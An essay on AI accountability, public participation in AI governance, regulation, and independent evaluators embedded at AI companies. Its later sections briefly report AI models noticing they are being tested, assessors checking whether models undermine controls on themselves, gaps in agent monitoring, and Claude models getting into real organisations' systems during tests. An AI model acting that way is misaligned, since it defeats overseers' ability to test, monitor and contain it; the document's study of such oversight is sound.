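When many people help to cause a harm, it is difficult to find anyone responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". In Robodebt, some officials designed the scheme, others advised ministers, ministers approved it, programmers wrote the software, and debt collectors pursued the money. Any of them could assume that somebody else had checked the law.

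Investigators have spent years working out who was to blame. SBS reports that a taskforce found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct, and that it named two of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission, and in March 2026 found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute either. The anti-corruption commission cleared Scott Morrison, a former social services minister who later became prime minister. He responded that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice.

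Morrison has a point that ministers can't check every technical detail themselves. But if everyone may rely on whoever came before them, nobody has to check. Responsibility also isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If ten officials each knew that a scheme was probably unlawful, and each could have stopped it, each is to blame for letting it go ahead, not just for a tenth of it. A programmer who had no way of knowing may not be to blame at all, even though she wrote the code.

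AI makes this harder because different organisations often hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. The developer of the bank's chatbot doesn't know the bank's loan terms, and the bank doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Records can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't give anyone a duty to act beforehand. An organisation can create that duty by naming one person who must be satisfied before launch that the system's purpose and method are lawful, and who has the power to stop the system.

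### What guardrails and product teams can do about purposes

Defenders of guardrails reply that nobody meant them to settle political questions. This is fair, but it means guardrails can't be the main remedy for harm that comes from a system's purpose. A company that calls its product ethical because it passed safety and fairness tests is claiming more than the tests support.

They also say that a product team can't decide whether a policy is just. Programmers who blocked a lawful welfare policy because they disliked it would be making a decision that belongs to elected officials. Hegseth made much the same complaint about Anthropic. But a team can ask to see written legal advice without making that decision. A team building something like Robodebt could test the averaging on old cases for which the department already had payslips, and report how many of the debts were false. It can also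 ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, as de Zwart did in Amsterdam. An engineer who gets no satisfactory answer can refuse to work on the project, which leaves the policy for others to decide.

Some guardrails do limit the purposes a system can be used for. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are meant to stop people from using Claude to develop them, however they word their requests. If the warehouse company's standing instructions were to find the lowest wage a desperate worker would accept, a model trained to refuse such requests might well decline.

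But the warehouse company could ask only how many days each worker's savings would last, then set the wages in a spreadsheet. The hardship fund would ask the same question. Requests for weapons instructions are easier to filter, because few people have a good reason to make them. To tell the company from the hardship fund, somebody would have to find out what the company does with the answers, and the workers would probably be the first to notice.

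## What participation by affected people adds

Even if the warehouse workers noticed how the company was setting their pay, somebody would still have to listen to them. Many critics of guardrails therefore want the people a system affects to take part in decisions about it.

Participation comes in degrees, depending on how much power people have. The company informs its workers if it tells them that it will use their bank records to set wages. It consults them if it asks what they think and then decides alone. It shares the decision if it needs the agreement of a committee on which workers have real votes. The workers hold a veto if they can stop the system even when every manager wants it. The best-known scale of this kind is Sherry Arnstein's "ladder", published in 1969 after years of conflict over urban renewal in American cities. A higher degree isn't better in every way, because a veto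 can stop a bad system but consultation may do more to improve the details of a good one.

The argument that participation makes AI safer or fairer has four steps:

1. Affected people know of harms that tests miss.
2. They can make those harms known to whoever decides.
3. What they say changes the system.
4. The changed system is safer or fairer.

Harms can drop out of the process at each step. If tests missed 80 harms and half of those remaining dropped out at each of four steps, participation would correct five. That would be worthwhile, but the other 75 would remain uncorrected.

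### What affected people know

Surveys about welfare give good evidence that other people can't simply guess what affected people think. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) questioned 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom were receiving benefits. Respondents chose, for example, between waiting eight weeks for a human decision on a claim and getting a faster one from an AI system with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection (Max Planck Society, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, 2025).

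People on benefits were less willing to accept the AI than people who weren't. People who weren't on benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when they were paid for accurate guesses. Telling participants they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose 20 per cent of the public is on benefits, roughly the share in the American sample, and that 30 per cent of claimants and 60 per cent of everyone else would accept the faster system. Then 54 per cent of the public would accept it, although 70 per cent of the people it judged would not. (The acceptance rates are invented.)

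The surveys suggest that officials who have never claimed benefits are poor substitutes for people who have. The surveys were about hypothetical systems, so they don't show that claimants know of particular faults.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, looked for faults in a system that a Dutch city uses to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The city describes the program, called Avola, in a public register of algorithms. The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman (which mediates between citizens and the city) and two from civil society organisations. Six of the eight marked up a large diagram of the system, adding what they thought was missing. The researchers then analysed the result with a method based on Leveson's STAMP.

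The outsiders asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments, what the program's incident reports contained, and what happened to complaints. One of the ombudsman's staff suggested that a check against official records might fail because the records were out of date. A caseworker who trusted the program might then refuse someone entitled to help. The researchers also read the city's assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

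This evidence is useful, but it concerns possible harms, and the researchers found no sign in the assessment that the program had violated anyone's rights. They compared the participants' knowledge with the register, which contains little information, so almost any informed person could have added to it. No welfare recipients took part, so the study supports involving people who help claimants more than it supports involving claimants themselves.

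*Co-Producing AI* (2025) also cites studies suggesting that frontline users can reveal risks that developers don't see. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper about AI recording in children's emergency care, cites work in which patients and caregivers wanted up-to-date information and an active part in diagnosis. The paper also shows that researchers rarely ask people what they want. A review of health-care AI screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with value-sensitive design, which builds technology around the values of the people it affects.

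But affected people can't see every harm. A Black patient whom the American health-care algorithm passed over had no way of knowing that it would have chosen an equally sick White patient. People tend to know about harms they experience, such as a fee they shouldn't have paid, but not about harms that appear only when someone compares groups.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

Knowing about a harm does little good if the knowledge never reaches anyone with power. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents about three uses of surveillance or AI by American public agencies to see what became of people's objections. One of these uses was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child mistreatment, the tool scores the family's risk.

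The county called community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. According to its records, it heard from child-welfare staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families whose data the tool uses.

One objection to the tool is that it treats poverty as a sign that parents will mistreat their children. Pandey and Saxena say that families made this objection in research published by Brown and colleagues in 2019, but no county document records anyone raising, considering or rejecting it. The documents record a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families. An ethical review that the county commissioned dealt mainly with how accurate the predictions were, and concluded that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

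Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it chooses the headings before it consults anybody. Those headings cover worries about data security but not the view that the county shouldn't score families at all, so the agency has in effect filtered out that view before the first meeting.

The documents are good evidence that families are missing from the record, but weaker evidence of why. Officials may have heard the objection and disagreed with it without writing it down. Brown and colleagues published their research three years after the tool went into use, and one of them, Vaithianathan, was the lead author of the report on developing it. At least one developer therefore knew what families thought. This makes the county's silence more striking, but it also means that the objection was heard more widely than the official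 documents suggest.

Affected people may also want different things. Parents under suspicion have reason to oppose the score, while some children would be safer if it prompted an investigation, and a small child can't speak at a meeting. *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that leaving out caseworkers, foster youth and foster families can harm the young people such tools are meant to protect. Adults who grew up in care might be especially useful, because some know what it is like to be left in a dangerous home or taken from a safe one. The paper also recommends starting with the problem instead of assuming that AI is the solution, which would give people a chance to object to using AI at all.

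### When objections change something

In Detroit, objections did reach the people in charge. The police had signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. In September 2020, after a long campaign against it, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly White cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway, and one member said crime victims wanted every available tool.

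Pandey and Saxena argue that Detroit's council turned a charge of racial injustice into a mere preference, which it could then outweigh. They may be right, but a council can listen to an objection and still vote against it, and the city's crime victims are also affected people.

A 2021 ordinance then required a public hearing and a council vote before the city deployed any new surveillance technology. It made an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies, and let the police decide what counted as one. Petty immediately objected that the police could use the exception repeatedly.

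Oakland, California, has gone further. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, its council must consider a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's relative success to four conditions: the power to refuse was written into law beforehand, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and it had to report on it every year.

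Even so, the commission has a right to be consulted but can only make recommendations, and the elected council holds the veto. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give it documents it requested.

Pandey and Saxena say that a single case in which co-design produced real accountability for a public AI system without outside legal authority would refute their argument, and that they found none in the literature they reviewed. Participation without legal force may still change a system. Amsterdam dropped age from its welfare model after its Participation Council commented, although it went ahead with the project, which the council opposed. In these cases, agencies were more willing to adjust a system than to abandon it.

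An agency may also consult people without intending to change anything, so that its decision looks more legitimate than it is. Participation for show can be worse than none, because it takes up people's time and lets the agency say truthfully that it asked the community. After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena think that repeatedly asking people to speak and then not answering them is itself harmful. One way to detect participation for show is to ask the agency, before it consults anyone, what it would have to hear to stop.

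### The participation ledger

Being able to check what became of each contribution would also help. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger, a machine-readable record that links what people contribute to the changes that follow.

Suppose a debt charity tells the bank from the earlier example that its system is collecting payments from customers who are still waiting to hear whether they can postpone them. The ledger would record who reported the problem, what they had consented to, whether the bank paid them, and what it changed in response. It would also contain a test in which an imaginary customer asks on Wednesday to postpone a payment due on Friday. The bank would run this test on every new version of the system. If a later version again took the payment before the customer had an answer, the test would fail and everyone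 with access to the ledger would know.

Mushkani also proposes two ways to give contributors some power and income. A capability voucher would let authorised community representatives request, limit or pause something the system can do. Participation credits would reward people whose tests keep finding faults.

The ledger's design comes from documents about four urban-planning projects. One of them had collected 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations for images of public spaces. Records of this kind of work are mostly narrative, so an outsider would struggle to tell which contributions had changed anything. The ledger could make that clear, but Mushkani has only checked that the record format works and hasn't yet tried the ledger in a system that people use.

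Its power would also depend on the organisation that adopted it. A voucher works only within limits that the bank has accepted, and somebody has to choose the representatives who hold one. Tests can check how a system behaves, but they don't give people a way to object to its existence. Pandey and Saxena would expect a more sophisticated record to filter out such objections just as a simple one does. A partial remedy is to give these objections their own entry in the ledger and require a public answer. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish people's demands not to use a system.

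*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory projects and records the stages at which people took part. The survey shows a need for better records.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

At least two sources document each project, but only 95 records name partner organisations. Just 29 give an end date, so it is often hard to tell how long participation lasted. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and warns that the collection is not a census.

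Only six of the projects are classed as public consultation. Mushkani included a project only if documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, which would exclude many consultations. That may explain the apparent conflict with an earlier survey, cited by Pandey and Saxena, in which most of more than 80 papers described participation that was only consultative. Because of this selection, the catalogue can't show how often participation makes a difference, and a documented way to influence decisions doesn't prove that anybody's view prevailed.

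### Public input into a chatbot's rules

A general-purpose chatbot affects so many people in so many ways that there is no obvious group to consult. Some developers have instead asked samples of the public which rules a model should follow.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. A constitution here is a list of principles for training the model itself. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible ones.

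Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score called group-aware consensus. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the statements they kept was about 0.72.

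*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but the process is stricter. The larger group had 708 members and the smaller had 386. A statement supported by 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one would have 69 per cent support overall but score only 0.27, so it would fail. If support were equal in both groups, a statement would need about 85 per cent in each to pass.

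However, the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose one participant in twenty is disabled, and disabled participants are spread evenly across the two groups. If they all oppose a statement that 90 per cent of each group supports, the statement still scores 0.81 and passes.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning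 about 53 of every 100 comparisons. This difference was barely statistically significant.

Because everything else was the same, the constitution probably caused the reduction in bias. But Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles without asking anyone, and the model would have turned out the same. The public contributed principles that the staff had left out or given less weight. It is also uncertain how closely the model followed the constitution's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle.

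OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four answers to each of a series of sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

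OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. This was consultation, because participants commented on answers that OpenAI had selected, not on the Spec itself, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned participants' reasons into written criteria for scoring answers. When 982 people compared new answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A shorter version of the criteria keeps at most four highly rated ones for each question and drops any that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Losing less common views is serious if people differ as much as *Cultivating Pluralism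 In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found far more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 leading language models.

AI could make it cheaper to consult more people, but it may also distort what they say. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which AI-written summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave each person an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf in a discussion about how to divide a budget for AI safety. Most of the 746 participants preferred to join the discussion themselves, but they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction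 between the single AI and joining in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

The same researchers ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence if it was instructed to write at length, to be less cooperative, or to state its preferences in numbers. The choice of AI model also affected its influence. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore have more say than others.

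Developers still make the final decisions about their models' rules. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits named authors, several Claude models, other contributors and external reviewers, but no public panel. Anthropic (2026) reports that it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears in late 2025, and that 64 per cent feared job losses from AI. The company can learn what worries people from a survey like this, but the survey gives them no part in its decisions.

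Some critics want much more participation. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making major decisions in private meetings. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would share in decisions only if companies and governments had to act on its conclusions; otherwise it would just be a better form of consultation.

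### Outcomes with and without participation

Hardly anyone has tested whether participation makes a system safer or fairer. The 2023 experiment comes closest, because it compared models trained with and without principles from the public, but it measured the models' answers on tests, not what happened to people. Anthis and colleagues compared three ways of taking part, but they measured how participants felt about the process and how their opinions changed.

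*The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, describes an algorithm that produced more equitable results than human-led methods when researchers evaluated it on historical data. But the improvement could have come from using an algorithm rather than from participation. To tell which, researchers would need to compare it with a similar algorithm that experts built alone.

Pandey and Saxena cite a study of the Allegheny tool. In it, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and White children in the rate at which the county investigated reports, but frontline caseworkers who could overrule it reduced the disparity to 9 per cent. However, they did this by using their judgement in individual cases rather than by helping to design the tool.

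None of these studies compares a public system built with affected people's participation to the same system built without it. A welfare agency with many offices could make this comparison by choosing half of them at random, giving a panel of claimants there the power to demand changes, and later counting wrongful refusals in both halves. Until somebody does this, the main support for the fourth step is the reasonable expectation that fixing a reported fault leaves fewer faults.

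### Who takes part, and what they may decide

People who volunteer for consultations tend to have more time, confidence or anger than others. How much this matters depends on what the organisation wants to learn. If one customer shows that the bank collected a payment too early, the fault is real even if she is unlike most customers. If the bank wants to know how long customers would be willing to wait for a human decision, it needs a representative sample. Even careful samples leave people out. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and their recruitment company couldn't track participants' race.

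Affected people can often contribute without technical expertise. A claimant can report that a letter made no sense without understanding the model's statistics. She may well need help to prove that the system wronged her, so de Troya and colleagues recommend also involving ombudsmen and civil society groups that already act for citizens. But intermediaries can end up replacing the people they speak for, as service providers did in Allegheny County's records.

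Participation also causes delay, which is harmful if the system would have helped people. Consulting people early reduces the delay, because a plan is easier to change than a finished program. In an emergency, such as a leak of customers' data, a company should fix the problem first and consult people afterwards.

The hardest problem is that a majority may support something harmful. Most of the public might accept a welfare system that most claimants reject, as in the example above. Giving every affected group a veto would prevent this, but any group could then block a system that helped others. Employees who had benefited from biased promotions, for instance, could veto a fairer method. Some protections, such as the right not to suffer racial discrimination, shouldn't depend on who comes to a meeting or how they vote, so they have to come from law.

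## What outside rules, audits and limits add

A law against racial discrimination protects a bank's customers even if none of them attends a meeting. But courts usually apply it after someone has suffered, so lawmakers who want to prevent harm have to decide what the bank must do beforehand.

A prescriptive rule tells firms exactly what to build or do, such as which filter to put on a chatbot. Coglianese and Crum doubt that AI can be regulated mainly through such rules. One rule suits every firm only if their products are similar and go wrong in similar ways. AI doesn't meet this condition because its uses are too varied and it changes too quickly, which is also why Coglianese and Crum reject the highway metaphor. Researchers at MIT have listed more than 1,000 AI risks.

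Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Knife safety depends on many measures rather than a single law. Airlines keep knives out of the cabin, hospitals count them after surgery, youth camps set age limits, and courts punish people who stab someone. Coglianese and Crum expect AI to need a similar mixture of measures.

### Making firms manage their own risks

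They mainly recommend management-based regulation, which requires firms to find and manage their own risks under supervision. A firm has to write down what its system is for and how it could cause harm, set up procedures to prevent that harm, check whether they work, and revise them. Regulators or independent auditors then inspect both the plan and what the firm does.

A regulator is unlikely to have a rule against the bank's particular mistake of collecting payments before answering requests to postpone them. Management-based regulation wouldn't need such a rule, because it would require the bank to look for these mistakes itself. The regulator would only have to judge whether the bank had looked properly.

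Coglianese and Crum offer evidence from two other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. Foodborne illness fell after regulators made food companies identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them. These results are encouraging, but outsiders can measure chemicals and count cases of food poisoning much more easily than they can count customers who got bad advice from a chatbot, since many of those customers never find out that it was bad. An AI regulator would therefore be less likely to notice that a firm's plan wasn't working.

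A firm may also comply only on paper, a form of the symbolic compliance that Kroll and colleagues describe. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may write their plans in "the most pro forma manner" if nobody checks, so they want audits. They suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plans might have asked for more night-time testing before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. That is a guess, but an auditor would have to examine what the plans covered, not just whether they existed, to raise the issue.

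Good management also doesn't make a bad purpose acceptable. The warehouse company that pays desperate workers less could write an excellent plan for keeping their bank records secure. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to ask whether a firm's goals match the public's, but if they don't, somebody has to be able to forbid the use. Regulators can combine management-based regulation with targeted prohibitions, and with specific instructions where the right response is clear. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm himself.

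### Standards, disclosure and liability

A regulator can also set a performance standard and let firms decide how to meet it. This works best for narrow tasks. A restaurant could test whether a model takes orders correctly, but the result would be weak evidence of whether the same model can safely answer questions about life-threatening allergies.

Another option is to make firms publish their test results, so that customers can compare products. But firms may then improve their scores without reducing the underlying problem. Coglianese and Crum note that ordinary customers struggle to understand the technical documents developers publish now.

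Liability makes firms pay for harm after it happens, so lawmakers don't have to predict the cause. But the threat of paying prevents harm only if enough people claim. Suppose the bank's early collections cost 1,000 customers £30 each, and the bank could have prevented them for £10,000. If every customer claimed, the bank would owe £30,000, and prevention would have saved it money. But if only one in ten claimed, it would owe £3,000, which is less than prevention would have cost.

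Claimants also have to work out whom to sue. The fault might lie with the model's developer, the supplier of its data, the bank or the user. Courts often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to show when a model behaves in ways nobody expected. Very strict liability would help claimants, but it might discourage useful products.

### Precise rules for each use

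Dhar and Sedoc want more precise rules that apply to how people use AI rather than to the technology itself. They draw on their experience with DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to imitate Aswath Damodaran, an expert on valuing companies. Damodaran gives the same answer if someone asks him to value a company twice in a day and there has been no news, but DBOT often doesn't, despite considerable effort to make it consistent.

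About two-thirds of DBOT's valuations lie within roughly 7 per cent of their average. If they follow a bell curve, about one run in twenty would value a share that averages $100 at less than $86 or more than $114. Dhar and Sedoc want the people who run and regulate AI to decide how much variation is acceptable for each use. A house designer might welcome some, but someone seeking financial advice probably wouldn't. They suggest requiring financial products to disclose how much their results vary.

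A tester could easily check this rule by running the system many times. But, as with deterministic filters, consistency doesn't show that the answers are right.

Dhar and Sedoc's model for the future is finance. Regulators fined many financial firms in the 1990s for failing their clients, and firms later created compliance departments to prevent foreseeable harm. This model is closer to management-based regulation than their call for precision suggests, because a compliance department has to look for problems that no rule mentions. Having a compliance department does not guarantee good behaviour, though, since banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis.

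Rules about use also don't cover harm that happens before a product reaches anyone, as when Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. Preventing that requires some rules for developers too.

### The case against presuming a need for guardrails

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study internet policy, objects to the presumption that AI needs guardrails. He was reviewing a draft report that California's governor requested after vetoing a bill to regulate the most advanced models. Mueller argues that most of the harms the draft lists, such as malware, fraud and discrimination, existed before these models, and that discrimination is often already illegal, whether a person or a machine does it. Where AI does create danger, he wants rules for the particular application. For example, he thinks software that helps fly a plane should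 meet aviation standards, because a general rule for all AI would not address the specific risks of flying.

Mueller particularly dislikes "anticipatory governance", which means regulating a technology before its harms are clear. The draft said regulators had missed an early chance to make the internet secure. Mueller replies that in 1975 nobody had yet defined the internet's protocol, and one company still had a monopoly on most American telephone service. He argues that regulators would have guessed wrong about most future problems, and that their controls might well have protected that monopoly. He thinks people can anticipate the effects of a technology for three or four years at most.

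Mueller's history is a good argument against detailed rules for the distant future, but a weaker one against making firms look for problems as they arise, because that doesn't require anyone to predict the future. Three or four years is also a long time in AI. Mueller wrote that there was no evidence that frontier models had changed cyberattacks much, but the incidents of 2026 have made that claim out of date.

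### What European and Australian law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. Coglianese and Crum emphasise that the Act requires risk management for high-risk systems to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout each system's life.

Two of the Act's other duties resemble guardrails discussed earlier. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine it for bias. Amsterdam's welfare model failed even though the city had examined and reweighted its data. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by overriding its output or stopping it. It also says overseers should be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but an employee can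 know about this tendency and still approve whatever the system recommends.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its first duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. So there is almost no evidence yet of how well the duties on data and oversight work.

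In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. These would have been legal requirements, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely mainly on existing laws and to set up an AI Safety Institute. Existing law can be enough if someone enforces it, but Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme ran for four years even though its income averaging was unlawful.

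### Letting outsiders look

Both management-based regulation and voluntary promises are much more useful if somebody outside the company can check them. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally. Much of the danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and models may notice that they are being tested.

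In September 2026 Amodei therefore promised to give evaluators working inside Anthropic continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

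In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work is limited in time and scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

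| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed topics |
| Removing information | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can require it for confidential information |
| Publishing | METR publishes without a company veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone from reporting a problem. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards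 for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. However, one important condition allows Apollo to explain the limits of its access publicly, so readers can judge how much its conclusions are worth.

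METR's first results from Anthropic show the value of such a right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

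METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's review influenced that decision.

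*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. The November review is some evidence that METR can criticise its host, but the disagreement was mild, and the review doesn't answer the objection about authority.

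A similar problem arises when a company pays its evaluator, because an evaluator that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

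The clearest sign that outside evaluation can improve safety comes from earlier work at OpenAI. METR reported in October 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that it had found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No published figures show how much harm the extended monitoring has prevented.

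### Promises to governments

Anthropic also pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

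The companies are supposed to hire their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. There may be good reasons for this, since auditors need time to prepare and could help write the standards. But without a standard, an audit can only describe what a company does, not establish that the company does enough.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful, because companies can often learn from each other's accidents. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it lets the signers decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

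### Slowing down

Even good auditors need time to find problems, and companies need time to fix them. Several developers have therefore proposed limits on how fast they build more capable models.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it worked on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

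*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That figure is a forecast from a model, but it is plausible that a six-week delay to one company's training run would cause a much shorter delay overall. The pause may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix faults that would otherwise have gone into the next model, though the length of the pause doesn't show whether it has.

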